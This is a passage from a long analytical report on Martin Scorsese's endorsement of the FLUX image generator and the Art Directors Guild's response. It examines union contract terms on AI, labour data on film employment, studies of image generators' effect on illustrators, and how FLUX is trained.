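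The Playlist offered a more hopeful reading, in which Scorsese uses his influence to make the technology more ethical. Black Forest Labs says he wants to keep "human taste, values, and judgment at the center". This would answer Riley if Scorsese had obtained something in return for his name, such as a commitment to license training images or pay illustrators who work with the software. Neither he nor the company has announced anything of the kind.

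### A trillion dollars and what film has to show for it

Riley gave no source or time period for his claim that companies had spent "1 Trillion" on generative AI. The number is defensible as a round figure for the whole AI boom. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, together spent roughly $650 billion on capital investments in 2024 and 2025, and they planned to spend about the same amount in 2026. By June, their total since the start of 2024 would have been approaching a trillion dollars. These sums include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, but they leave out every other company.

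The figure is a poor measure for film, though, because most of the money has gone into data centres and chips, which mainly serve chatbots, programming tools and other business software. Black Forest Labs's seed round and its $300 million round add up to $331 million, or about 0.03 per cent of a trillion dollars. If AI has done little for cinema so far, one reason may be that hardly any of the spending was meant for cinema.

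Generated footage had already appeared in finished productions by the time Riley wrote. In July 2025, Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said that the Argentine series *El Eternauta* had used generative AI for a shot of a collapsing building, and that the crew had finished it ten times faster than they could have with conventional effects. The Tribeca feature went much further in its use of AI, but a festival premiere doesn't show that AI had changed what most people watch.

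Filmmakers' interest in AI was certainly growing. Piwoński names Ben Affleck and Steven Soderbergh among those who speak openly about using it, and Ruimy lists a dozen filmmakers who are "exploring or engaging with" it. Ruimy's list combines curious filmmakers with regular users, so treating it as a measure of adoption would overstate how many use AI. It includes Paul Schrader, who expressed both caution and admiration in a speech the week before the Scorsese announcement. Westfield quotes him as saying in the speech that AI "does not create — it combines".

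As of 2026, generative AI has probably entered film production in many places without yet transforming it. It may have spread furthest unnoticed in planning, since viewers can't see whether a director planned a shot with FLUX, a pencil or nothing at all. Riley's test of whether AI is "changing film yet" would miss such use.

His "yet" also matters because films take far longer to make than image generators take to improve. The Playlist expects *What Happens at Night* in late 2027, about two years after Scorsese joined the company. Any film that directors began planning with the software in 2026 is unlikely to come out by the end of that year.

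In early June, Ruimy judged from Black Forest Labs' website that the company made tools for pre-production, not AI for use during filming, "For now, at least." The company now lists a video model, FLUX 3 Video, alongside its image generators. Scorsese recommended FLUX only for storyboards, but his name advertises the whole brand, including products that make moving footage. A director who uses a program privately can stop when its purpose changes, but if he has endorsed it, the company can keep showing his testimonial to new customers.

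### Openness, and the comparison with James Cameron

Scorsese's defenders could reply that he was at least open about using AI. He said publicly which software he had tried and what he thought it was good for, and the guild was able to answer him within a week. A director could easily generate storyboards in secret, which would leave the artists with nobody to argue with. If directors conclude from Scorsese's treatment that they should keep quiet, the guild will find it harder to know how much of its members' work is at stake.

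Followed strictly, Riley's distinction rewards directors who hide their use of the software. He would have sneered in private at a director who used it privately, but he publicly attacked the one who admitted to it.

A director can be open about a tool without joining the company that sells it. Scorsese could have told an interviewer that he had tried FLUX and liked it, much as Peter Jackson discussed AI at Cannes. That would have given artists the same information without lending his name to a sales campaign. His openness was also incomplete. He signed on in 2025, but the public heard about it only in June 2026, and the terms are still private.

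James Cameron made almost the opposite choice when he joined the board of Stability AI and then released *Avatar: Fire and Ash* with a no-AI message. TheWrap paraphrased the message as saying that AI was not used "in any capacity", which would be a sweeping claim for a film so dependent on computers. The message was probably about generative AI, which produces new pictures, sound or text.

Cameron has a stronger formal tie to an AI company than Scorsese does. A board member normally helps oversee management and has legal duties to the company, while an adviser usually has neither responsibility. Riley's objection to lending prestige should therefore apply to Cameron as well, because his seat on the board shows investors and studios that a leading director takes the company seriously. But Cameron's notice presents the absence of AI as a selling point, whereas the Black Forest Labs video promotes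 its use.

Cameron's seat on the board is compatible with the notice about *Fire and Ash*. In a 2025 podcast interview, he said he had joined the board to understand the technology and bring it into visual effects, where he hoped to halve the cost of large films without laying off half the staff. He had also shot much of *Fire and Ash* years before he joined. The notice therefore applies to one film and is little guide to how he will make the next.

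The comparison also shows that what such a notice rules out depends on its wording. A promise that no generated images appear on screen would still let a director plan the whole film with an image generator, while a promise that nobody used AI in any capacity would rule out even one generated storyboard. If Scorsese did use FLUX on one scene of *What Happens at Night*, the film could honestly carry only the first notice, though viewers could not tell this from watching it.

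## Whether storyboarding is reserved for union artists

The guild wrote that FLUX does jobs that are "rightfully the jurisdiction" of its members, which could be a claim about a contract or about fairness. If a contract reserves storyboarding for guild members, a producer who gives the work to someone else may have to go to arbitration. The fairness claim is that directors should hire the artists even if no contract requires it. The guild's contractual claim is much weaker than its fairness claim.

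### Who signs the contract and whom it binds

Hollywood crews work under two layers of contract. IATSE's 2024 Basic Agreement with the producers affects about 50,000 people, according to ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal*. Beneath it, each local union, including the Art Directors Guild (Local 800), has its own agreement that describes its crafts and sets their wages.

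The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) signed the contract for the employers, a long list of companies that includes the major studios, Netflix and Apple. The contract binds these companies and any that join later. Neither Scorsese nor Black Forest Labs is on the list. A film company that has not signed can still come under the contract if it hires its crew through a payroll company that has signed, so the list alone is not enough to tell whether a particular film is a union film.

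The union's jurisdiction works mainly through hiring. When a covered company hires someone in Los Angeles County to do one of the listed crafts, that person must join the union, or at least offer to pay its fees and dues, after 30 days. The company must also give preference to people who have done such work for covered employers before. These rules govern whom a producer hires as an illustrator and on what terms, but they do not require the producer to hire one.

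If the two sides can't settle a grievance, the union takes it to arbitration, where a neutral outsider decides. IATSE has agreed not to sanction a strike by a West Coast local unless a producer commits a material breach of the Basic Agreement. Even then, IATSE's president must first meet with the AMPTP's president.

Unions also use "jurisdiction" for work they believe should be theirs but have not yet organised. In 2011, the guild set up a website to recruit computer previsualisation artists. Below the Line, a trade publication, quoted the site's claim that the guild "has jurisdiction over previs" because the work mirrored what its members did. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *Art Directors Guild makes designs on ‘previs’ workers* (2011) described the site's purpose as explaining to those artists how to organise their workplaces and join. Under the Basic Agreement, a new craft comes under the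 contract only when producers recognise the union as its representative or the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union representation, designates the union as such. Storyboarding by illustrators is a long-established guild craft, so the guild's position is stronger than it was with previsualisation. But a union's use of the word "jurisdiction" does not by itself prove that anyone has broken a contract.

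### What the 2024 contract lets producers do with AI

The AI terms are in Article L of the Basic Agreement, which took effect on 4 August 2024. It defines generative AI as technology that produces new content, including images, so it plainly covers FLUX. Its main provisions are these:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Existing tools | Producers may keep using digital technology as they have in the past, including for previsualisation. |
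| New tools | Producers may use AI for creative elements. They may require employees to use it or to work from its output, and those employees stay under their union contract while they do. |
| Displacement | Producers may not require employees to supply prompts "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee". |
| Consultation | Employees whom a producer requires to use AI may ask to discuss the decision, if the production schedule leaves time. |
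| Producer's control | Producers may insist that employees get consent before using AI, and may reject the results. |
| Legal claims | Producers must defend employees against claims over AI output, provided the employees followed company policy and were not grossly negligent. |
| Training | A joint committee designs courses in AI tools and in the skills needed to move to other union jobs. |
| Meetings | IATSE may call industry-wide meetings at least twice a year and a meeting with each producer every quarter. |
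| Disputes | An arbitrator may order any remedy except an injunction, and may not prohibit or restrict the use of an AI system or its output. |
| Scope | Article L does not change which work the union contracts cover. |

A separate clause forbids producers to scan an employee's face or voice for use in a film without consent.

The protection against displacement is narrow. The clause forbids a producer from ordering one storyboard artist to generate boards from prompts so that another can be let go. It does not mention a producer who writes the prompts himself, or an artist who chooses to use the software.

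At the quarterly meetings, each producer must identify any significant new AI technology it uses or plans to use that may affect union members. The guild could learn this way that a studio was generating storyboards with AI. However, IATSE may send at most eight representatives, who must sign confidentiality agreements, so they may not be free to tell the illustrators what they heard.

Under a letter attached to the contract, producers must negotiate over the effects of AI on employees if the union asks, as far as the law requires. The letter also extends the "Technological Change" clauses in many local agreements to the locals that lacked them. World Socialist Web Site (2024), a partisan publication hostile to the deal, quotes the trade paper Variety as saying that members who lose their jobs to AI are entitled to severance pay. That right probably comes from these clauses.

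But the same letter lets a producer experiment with an AI system to find out whether it works well enough. Such an experiment does not count as a technological change, and the producer has no obligations beyond the terms of Article L. Scorsese said he had "tested this out on a scene", which closely resembles such an experiment. If the contract covered the film's producer and the software was used only on that scene, the guild would have had little basis for a complaint under these clauses.

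### Why some of the guild's own members voted no

IATSE's members voted on the contract in July 2024. In the days before the vote closed, members of the guild's Set Designers Council circulated a memo recommending a no vote, and eight council members from the illustrators' craft signed another, according to TheWrap's *These IATSE Artists Are Voting ‘No’ on Their Next Contract*. IATSE representatives said the guild had not authorised the set designers' memo for release.

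The illustrators' main objection was that they could not refuse to use AI. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) had won a rule that studios could not force writers to use it, but an illustrator who disliked image generators could only ask for a consultation. Zach Berger, the lead creature designer of *Avatar: The Way of Water*, had served on his guild's AI task force and found none of its proposals in the deal. Three people familiar with the preparations told TheWrap that IATSE task forces had proposed terms like the writers', but none of the three knew when those terms were dropped.

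The dissenters also doubted that the displacement clause could be enforced. Phil Saunders, a concept designer who worked on Iron Man's suits, pointed out that the guild has no minimum staffing rule. He imagined a job that would normally take ten illustrators three months but now takes two illustrators three weeks. Paid work would fall from about 130 weeks to six. The producer would have hired eight fewer illustrators without dismissing anyone, so it would be hard to prove to an arbitrator that those eight had been displaced.

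Ivy Kagan Bierman, who heads the entertainment labour practice at a law firm, took almost the opposite view in Loeb & Loeb's *How IATSE's AI Protections Are More Evolved Than the Other Guilds* (2024). She praised the deal for stopping producers from using AI to displace employees and for ensuring that one employee's use of AI did not displace another. The signed text matches her second claim, but Article L contains no general ban on displacing people with AI, so Saunders's reading is closer to the wording.

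A union insider told TheWrap that IATSE takes "employee" in Article L to mean a member of the local that covers the work. Under that reading, if a studio chose to use AI for concept design, only guild members could do the prompting. IATSE bases this on what the two sides said on the record during the talks, which unions can use as evidence in a dispute. Saunders was unconvinced, saying that "if it's not in the language, it doesn't exist". He expected producers to design a film themselves before it reached an art department.

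The storyboard artist Chris Brandt, whose credits include *Hidden Figures*, correctly predicted that the contract would pass, because it also raised pay and improved safety. He said he saw no future for himself in the industry if the contract passed.

### Which union covers storyboards made in New York

Scorsese made the pictures in the video in his New York office. Film designers and scenic artists in New York usually belong to United Scenic Artists, Local USA 829, rather than the Art Directors Guild. Both unions are part of IATSE. United Scenic Artists' *Joining Local USA 829* lists storyboard artists among the local's film crafts, as does the union's account of its history.

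The local's contract with the studios is less explicit. United Scenic Artists' *Motion Picture Production Agreement with Major Producers*, which runs to 30 September 2027, covers films made in New York City, neighbouring Nassau County and the Meadowlands in New Jersey. It does not include storyboard artists in its list of covered jobs or its main wage tables. However, the art director "may execute and be responsible for" illustrations and "continuity sketches", apparently an older term for storyboards. This makes storyboards part of the art department's work, but the word "may" is weak evidence that the work is reserved for union artists.

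The contract also applies only when the studio is the employer. It excludes genuine negative pick-ups, in which a studio agrees to buy a film that another company makes.

Local 829 therefore has the better claim to the storyboards for a film both prepared and shot in New York. The guild could have a claim if the producer hired the artist in Los Angeles and sent them to New York, because the Basic Agreement also covers people hired in Los Angeles County to work elsewhere. Jurisdiction is less clear for a film planned in New York and shot abroad. Another contract, the Area Standards Agreement, sets the terms for most of the rest of the United States, according to IATSE Local 80's *Local Agreements*.

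The guild ignored this geography in its statement, which claimed the work for "Art Directors Guild Local 800 artists and designers", as quoted by Dark Horizons. The statement is understandable as a defence of storyboard artists in general, but Local 800 was probably the wrong local to make a contractual claim about what Scorsese did in his New York office.

### Four cases

The contractual claim also depends on who makes the picture and for whom. Each case assumes a Los Angeles production whose producer has signed the Basic Agreement, the setting most favourable to the guild.

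A director's own storyboard sketches are very unlikely to breach the contract, because the director is not working as an illustrator and the producer has not hired anyone outside the union to do an illustrator's job. If the director then wants finished boards, the producer hires an illustrator on union terms. Scorsese says he has sketched his own storyboards for 70 years, and the guild's statement did not object to this.

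If a director prompts an image generator himself, the guild has an argument, though not a strong one. The displacement clause does not apply, because the producer isn't requiring any employee to write prompts. Article L also doesn't change the scope of union work, so if a director could draw a street for his production designer before 2024, he can presumably generate one now. The guild could reply that a detailed image, unlike a stick figure, does the job of an illustrator's finished board. It could also rely on IATSE's understanding that only members of the relevant local may operate AI that a studio brings in for design work. This argument would be stronger if the studio had bought the software for the production than if the director had paid for his own subscription.

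The video differs from this case in that Black Forest Labs staff typed the prompts. If a producer paid an outside company to generate storyboards for a film, the guild could ask whether the producer was contracting out union work, which the Basic Agreement covers in a separate article.

The guild's case is strongest when a producer has an assistant prompt the software instead of hiring an illustrator. The producer has then assigned an employee to make storyboards that an illustrator would otherwise have drawn. If the assistant is outside the union, the guild can argue that the producer gave its members' work to someone the contract doesn't allow to do it. If the assistant belongs to the union, the displacement clause may also apply.

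Even so, the guild could lose. The producer might argue that the pictures were only rough references, or that the film never had an illustrator to displace. If the guild won, an arbitrator could order the producer to pay for the lost work but could not order it to stop generating storyboards. A large studio might pay the award and keep using the software, particularly if the software saved more than the award cost.

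**A director appears in an advertisement for the software.** Advertisements come under different contracts. IATSE (2025) lists a minimum of $1,315.49 a day for a production designer or art director in Los Angeles under its agreement with commercial producers. SAG-AFTRA (2025), the actors' union, negotiated a separate agreement with an industry committee for performers in commercials. If a company covered by IATSE's commercials agreement filmed the Black Forest Labs video, it may have owed its crew union terms, but praising a product on camera is not an illustrator's job.

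The guild's charge that his promotion "circumvents" its members therefore has no evident basis in the contract, which may explain why the guild issued a statement but did not announce a grievance. To file one, it would have needed a covered employer, a film and work that should have gone to a member, and the video supplied none of these.

### The claim about fairness

The guild can argue that directors should hire artists even if no one has breached a contract. A producer may be entitled to make a film without a storyboard artist and still treat artists badly by replacing them with software, especially artists who helped the producer's earlier films succeed.

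Members also have a practical reason to care about work that no contract guarantees them. Employers pay into the union's health and pension plans on behalf of the people they hire. Matthew Cunningham, who designs vehicles for films and opposed the 2024 deal, told TheWrap that fewer working members would mean smaller contributions, less bargaining power and a weaker union. One director generating a storyboard makes almost no difference, but if the practice became common, it could affect even members who keep their jobs.

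However, no illustrator was paid for Scorsese's pencil sketches either, so the argument needs a reason why those were acceptable. The most plausible one is that a sketch leaves the detailed drawing to be done, while a generated picture may look finished enough for a producer to skip that step. If so, whether Scorsese acted fairly depends on how the pictures were used. The artists lost little if he gave them to a production designer whose illustrators then developed them. But if the pictures replaced drawings that the production would otherwise have paid for, the guild has a legitimate complaint, even if it could not win an arbitration.

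### What other unions won in 2026

Unions can turn an argument about fairness into an enforceable right through bargaining. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, a guide for employers by the law firm Jackson Lewis, compares the new AI terms that writers, actors and directors negotiated in 2026.

The writers strengthened their existing protections. Studios must now notify the WGA in writing when they license writers' material to train a commercial AI system that is open to the public. The union can then discuss the arrangement and what Loeb & Loeb's *Navigating Guild and Union AI Positions* calls "potential remuneration". Article L does not give illustrators comparable notice about their drawings.

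SAG-AFTRA tightened the rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of performers. It also won the right to bargain when a producer wants to use a synthetic performer, a character generated by AI, in a human role that a human performer would otherwise have played. A similar clause for illustrators would fit the case of the producer's assistant well, because the guild would need to show only that an artist would otherwise have drawn the boards, not that anyone had lost an existing job. Under the actors' clause, though, a producer can still use a synthetic performer after bargaining.

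The Directors Guild of America (DGA) reinforced directors' creative authority over AI-generated footage and obtained more information about how studios use AI. Employers will also pay for a training programme. According to the guild's *DGA Contract Highlights* (2023), its previous deal had already ensured that AI would not replace its members or take over their duties, a promise that illustrators lack. The union wrote this summary to recommend its own deal, so the contract's wording may be more qualified. Still, Scorsese's endorsement looks awkward, because he was recommending AI for work done by artists who had weaker protection against it than directors had.

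None of these terms applies to storyboard artists. Their next chance to negotiate similar terms comes when the Basic Agreement expires on 31 July 2027. Either side can request talks by giving notice by 1 May, and the talks must then begin within 30 days of that date. Neither IATSE nor the guild is known to have published its AI demands. TheWrap reported that in 2024 IATSE was asking members to tell their locals how studios were using programs such as the image generator Midjourney. Reports of producers generating storyboards instead of paying an illustrator would help the guild more in those talks than Scorsese's video, which does not identify a lost job.

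## Whether image generators are taking art department jobs

An image generator can change how an art department works without anyone losing pay. Suppose a film would normally hire a storyboard artist for eight weeks. If the artist uses the software to fill in backgrounds and spends the spare time on harder shots, the software has automated a task. If the producer books the artist for only five weeks, the artist has lost three weeks of work. Another producer may decide that the director's generated pictures are good enough and hire no artist. The job itself disappears if most producers stop budgeting for storyboard artists.

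A timed comparison of the same work with and without an image generator can show that the software automates a task. The CineVision experiment made such a comparison, and Scorsese's claim of saved time is weaker evidence of the same kind. To show that hours have fallen, researchers would need payroll records from similar films. A decision not to hire is harder to detect because nobody is dismissed, so they would have to compare productions that use image generators with similar ones that don't. To show that a job is disappearing, they would need several years of hiring figures for that craft, with a larger fall than the general state of the industry could explain.

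### The fall in guild membership

Sances said the guild had 3,492 members in 2022 and 2,966 in 2025, a 15.1% decline. He mentioned the decline alongside a shrinking industry and worries about AI, but gave no source for either membership figure.

The first number matches the "approximately 3,492 members" given in Cause IQ's *Art Directors Guild Local 800 of the IATSE*, a profile on a site that compiles data about non-profits. That figure apparently comes from the guild's federal tax return, but the profile lists returns for both 2022 and 2023, so the year of the count is uncertain. The second number may come from the separate financial report that unions file each year with the US Department of Labor. These reports are public, according to the Office of Labor-Management Standards' *OLMS Data Visualization Announcement*, and those from large unions include a member count.

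The guild has given other totals in its publicity. In a notice about its annual awards, the Art Directors Guild (2025) said it represented 3,300 members, which would make the fall since 2022 only 5.5%. Nelson Coates, its president until May 2024, spoke of "our 3,100 members" in an undated SHOOTonline report. The guild may have repeated old round numbers, or the counts may treat retired members differently. According to a Department of Labor fact sheet, a revised form will require unions to report retired members, which suggests that earlier reports did not always show them.

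Even an exact count of guild members would be a poor measure of how much work they have. Illustrators without jobs may keep paying dues for years, and production designers who retire leave the rolls even though they didn't lose a job. The total also combines all of the guild's crafts, so it can fall because scenic painters leave, which is not evidence about FLUX's effect on jobs.

The guild's income is another rough indicator. Its programme revenue, probably mostly dues and fees, fell from $8.28 million in 2022 to $6.67 million in 2023, then rose to $7.39 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *International Alliance Theatrical Stage Employees & Moving Picture*. This pattern fits the 2023 strikes better than a steady replacement of artists by software, though a change in dues rates could also have affected the total.

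### The contraction in film production

The American film industry shrank over the same years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), employment in film and video production peaked at 289,100 in October 2022 and fell to 185,200 by February 2026. The February figure is preliminary and January's was 200,200, so the bureau's summary of a drop of about 100,000 from the peak is more reliable than any single month's figure.

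Filming in Los Angeles fell even further. FilmLA, the city and county's film office, counts shooting days from the permits it issues. It reported 36,792 days for 2022 in *Los Angeles Area Filming Maintains Pre-Pandemic Levels Through 2022* (2023) and 19,694 for 2025 in *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2022–25 |
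|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US film and video production jobs (average for the year) | 280,000 | 228,000 | 217,000 | 193,000 | −31% |
| Los Angeles shooting days | 36,792 | 24,873 | 23,480 | 19,694 | −46% |
| Guild members, as reported by Sances | 3,492 | – | – | 2,966 | −15% |

The guild therefore lost a smaller share of its members than the industry lost of its jobs. Art departments may still have lost as much work as the rest of the industry, because people often lose work long before they leave a union. But the industry's contraction could explain the whole drop in membership, so the figures show no additional loss to attribute to AI.

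AI may be less responsible for the job losses than the timing suggests. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became publicly available in the summer of 2022, only months before employment peaked, so almost any measure of Hollywood work looks worse after their release than before it. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. film shoots dive 20% in final quarter of 2022* (2023) reported that studios were already reducing production that autumn, after a surge driven by streaming and the end of pandemic shutdowns. Employment fell by 37,300 between October 2022 and April 2023, before the writers' strike began in May. Few productions can have been relying on image generators by then.

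The strikes then stopped much of the remaining production. Writers were on strike until late September 2023, and actors from July until November. Los Angeles shooting days fell 32.4% that year, according to FilmLA's *Season of Strikes Leaves LA Filming Near Lowest-Ever Levels* (2024). A studio that has suspended production has little reason to pay for storyboards, whether they are made by an artist or an image generator.

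Employment recovered to 232,800 by February 2024 but fell again to 196,800 by November. AI is a more plausible cause of this second fall because the software had improved and the strikes were over. But filming was also still declining, which AI storyboarding can't directly explain, because a production that generates its storyboards with AI still has to film the scenes.

AI-generated footage could reduce filming, especially in advertising. FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026) reports that commercials had 21.5% fewer shooting days in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but it does not attribute the fall to AI. Commercials are ineligible for California's film tax credit, which gives advertisers less reason to shoot there.

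Some of the work moved elsewhere. A California State Assembly document cites an Otis College report that found Los Angeles County's share of American film and television employment had fallen from 35% to 27% in 2023. A production that moves from Los Angeles to Atlanta may reduce work for the guild's members without changing total national employment, while one that moves to London reduces both.

The decline continued in 2026, though more slowly. FilmLA counted 5,121 shooting days in the first quarter (*Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming*, 2026) and 4,711 in the second. In *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, Fuster (2026) reported 4,171 for the third, which left the nine-month total 7.1% below the same period of 2025. Fuster noted that film and television shooting held roughly steady in the third quarter, helped by productions that received California tax credits.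 These productions accounted for 40% of scripted location shooting, double their share a year earlier.

Counts of shooting days are an incomplete measure of demand for designers because they leave out work on soundstages, where art departments build many of their sets. Neither these counts nor the national job figures can rule out an effect of AI. If software had taken 2% of art department work while production fell by a third, totals this broad would not show the 2% separately.

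### Why the guild suspended its training programme

In May 2024 the guild suspended its Production Design Initiative, which placed newcomers as assistants in art departments. In a memo to applicants quoted by TheWrap, the guild cited a "serious downturn in current employment opportunities", which TheWrap linked to the slow return of work after the strikes. Some reports have linked the suspension to AI, but that was not the reason the guild gave.

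An IndieWire article, reposted on the blog The Weaker Party (2024), said the guild had put unemployment among its members at 75%. The guild told applicants that "we cannot in good conscience encourage you to pursue our profession" while so many members were out of work. IndieWire also mentioned the pandemic, rising costs and production moving overseas. Neither outlet quoted any passage from the memo that mentions AI.

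The 75% figure may partly reflect normal gaps between jobs, since film workers move from one short job to another and many are out of work at any moment, even in a good year. The guild has about 3,000 members, so the figure would mean about 2,250 people without work, more than four times the number who left the guild between 2022 and 2025. Membership is therefore a poor guide to employment, although the guild did not explain how it calculated the percentage.

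The suspension was also temporary. In March 2025, Wolters (2025) announced in *Art Directors Guild* that applications for that year's programme were open. According to the Art Directors Guild's *PDI/Art Dept Initiative* (2025), the guild's art directors' branch runs and funds the programme, and participants work as "Design Assistants". The programme mainly prepared people for design and administrative work, so even if AI had influenced the decision to suspend it, the suspension would be weak evidence about storyboard artists.

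### What the CVL survey predicted

The best-known forecast of AI's effect on Hollywood jobs is *Future Unscripted*, which the consulting firm CVL Economics published in January 2024. The Animation Guild, which represents Hollywood's animation workers, commissioned it with the Concept Art Association and two other groups. When the Art Directors Guild attacked Scorsese, Consequence's *Art Directors Guild Slams Martin Scorsese for “Turning His Back” on Artists* cited a 2024 study commissioned by the Animation Guild and the Concept Art Association, and quoted a line about "a lot of role consolidation and reduction".

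CVL surveyed 300 executives and managers in the entertainment industry in late 2023. Three-quarters said generative AI had already helped eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their part of the business. CVL estimated that by 2026 the technology would disrupt about 118,500 American jobs in film, television and animation, or 21.4% of the total.

Executives are useful to ask because they decide whom to hire, but a yes could have meant either that a manager gave one artist the duties of two or that a manager closed a department. The sponsors represented artists who had reason to fear AI, although this gave the executives no obvious motive to exaggerate.

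Official employment figures cannot show whether CVL's forecast came true, because CVL counted a job as disrupted even if it was only merged with another. American film and video production employment fell by 18.7% between December 2023, when CVL finished the survey, and February 2026, but it could have fallen this far because studios made less. This percentage and CVL's also describe different workforces. CVL's implies a total of roughly 554,000 jobs, more than twice as many as the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in film and video production at the time.

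### Evidence from freelance markets

The most convincing evidence that image generators reduce paid work comes from websites where clients hire freelancers, because researchers can compare demand for pictures with demand for services the software can't easily provide. If demand for pictures falls further than demand for those other services after image generators appear, AI is a better explanation than a general slump.

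Demirci, Hannane and Zhu used this method in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025) to study job posts on a large international freelancing platform. After the release of image generators, posts for image creation, which included graphic design and 3D modelling, fell by 17% relative to jobs that depended more on manual skills. This is evidence that some clients were not hiring, which would be the hardest effect to see in film. The study cannot show whether those clients used an image generator, asked an employee to do the work or went without the picture.

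Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). After the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, freelancers in design, image editing and art took on 3.7% fewer jobs a month than those in less affected fields, and their monthly earnings fell by 9.4%. Earnings fell more than the number of jobs, so the remaining jobs must have been smaller or worse paid on average. In a parallel analysis of ChatGPT, they found that a strong record with previous clients did not protect freelancers.

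The 17% and 3.7% figures are compatible because the first measures how much work clients advertised on one platform, while the second measures how much work freelancers obtained on another.

Both studies support the guild's fear that clients will stop paying for some pictures once they can generate them, but neither gives a percentage that can be applied to a film crew. A client who wants a picture for a website may need only one image, can judge it alone and loses little if a detail is wrong. A storyboard artist is harder to replace with an image generator because the job may involve working with a director for weeks, keeping a location consistent over hundreds of panels and changing them when the production designer moves a wall.

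Freelancers on these platforms also compete on price worldwide, whereas a union contract sets minimum rates for film illustrators. If AI reduced demand for storyboard artists, the result would probably be shorter bookings or fewer artists hired rather than lower weekly rates. The studies could understate today's effect because they cover the first image generators, which were much worse than FLUX.2 at keeping a character or place consistent.

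In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Goldberg and Lam studied an online image marketplace that began accepting AI-generated pictures. Buyers had more and better images to choose from, but some sellers who did not use AI were crowded out even as the market grew. The comparison with film is loose because a stock image already exists when a buyer finds it, while a film illustrator draws for a particular script.

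### What artists report

Surveys can record lost commissions that employment figures miss, provided artists know why the work stopped. The Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members in January 2024 and received about 800 replies. Of the illustrators who answered, 26% said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income.

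These results are serious but probably not typical of film. The society's illustrators mostly work on books, and members who had lost work had more reason to reply. Some illustrators may blame AI when a publisher has only cut its budget. Others may not know they have lost work to AI, because a client who switches to an image generator has no need to tell them.

Many concept artists work in video games, where their job is similar to that of concept artists in film. In the Game Developers Conference's 2026 industry survey, 64% of visual and technical artists thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry. This figure measures opinion, and an artist may dislike the technology because of the images it was trained on or the look of its pictures without having lost a commission.

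The evidence on film illustrators is mostly individual testimony. In 2024, guild members told TheWrap that they doubted their contract's AI terms would protect them. They were mainly predicting what producers would do. Their predictions deserve weight because the members know how producers hire, but such predictions cannot establish how many productions have since gone without an illustrator.

### Whether cheaper planning could create work

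In the hopeful case, AI storyboards lower costs, and producers respond by making more films or planning each one more thoroughly. The amount of work for storyboard artists depends on how many jobs there are and how long each one lasts. If software cut an eight-week job to three weeks, producers would have to hire artists for about 2.7 times as many projects to keep total paid work the same.

Cheaper storyboards are unlikely to increase the number of films much. If an artist cost $4,000 a week, saving five weeks would save $20,000, or 0.1% of a $20 million budget. Very few films of that size go unmade because they are $20,000 short. Shooting in Los Angeles declined even after California expanded its film tax credit, which Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass, quoted by FilmLA, described as worth $750 million.

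Image generators will probably lead directors to storyboard more scenes. A director who could afford boards only for a car chase might now plan the conversations too. But the extra boards create paid work only if the producer wants an artist to make or correct them. If the director generates all the boards alone, the film could have more of them without employing a storyboard artist.

Demand for skilled artists could hold up better than demand for simple drawings. Demirci and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, the remaining jobs in fields exposed to automation were more complex and offered higher pay. If film followed the same pattern, producers might generate rough panels but still hire an illustrator for a difficult sequence, such as a stunt that has to fit a measured set. Experienced artists could then keep well-paid work while beginners found fewer of the simple jobs they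 used to learn on.

### How to separate AI from the slump

Researchers could compare the guild's illustrators with its scenic artists, much like the comparisons in the freelance studies. Image generators can make pictures, as illustrators do, but can't paint physical sets, as scenic artists do. Both groups lose work when a studio cancels a film. If AI is also replacing illustrators, then on films that go ahead, their hours should fall more than scenic artists' hours.

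Records of employers' contributions to the union's health and pension plans probably contain much of the necessary information, but neither the guild nor the plans are known to have published hours for each craft. To connect a fall in illustrators' hours with AI, researchers would also need to know which productions used AI to generate their storyboards. They would need data from more than a few films, because a drama set in ordinary apartments may need many storyboards and hardly any scenic painting, while a fantasy film may need a great deal of both. Such differences should largely even out over several hundred productions.

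## Whether the training images were taken without consent

Apart from any loss of work, the guild objects to FLUX because it believes the software was trained on its members' pictures. In the statement that The Playlist reprinted, it wrote that developers had probably scraped the pictures from the internet "without consent, credit, compensation, or transparency".

Lack of consent, lack of payment, lack of credit and lack of disclosure are four different charges, and a developer could be guilty of some but not others. For example, a stock-photo agency might sell a developer the right to train on a million photographs. The photographers may have agreed to this and may get a share of the money, but the developer might never credit them or tell the public about the deal. Another developer might publish a complete list of pictures that it copied without asking anyone.

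The guild is almost certainly right that image generators learn from large amounts of copyrighted work, because copyright covers almost every modern drawing or photograph from the moment somebody makes it. But some owners have agreed to let developers use their pictures, so the fact that a picture is copyrighted does not establish that it was taken without permission.

### How FLUX learns from a picture

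Black Forest Labs has published its basic training method, which it calls rectified flow. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe how it works in the company's editing model. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, learns to turn random noise into pictures:

1. The computer takes a training picture, x, and some random noise, n.
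2. It picks a number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two as (1 − t)x + tn. At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise.
3. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the picture's caption, and predicts n − x, the difference between the noise and the picture.
4. The computer compares this prediction with the true difference and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the squared error. It then repeats the process with other pictures and other noise.

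A real picture consists of many thousands of numbers, and the same arithmetic applies to each. If x = 2, n = −1 and t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and the correct prediction is −1 − 2 = −3.

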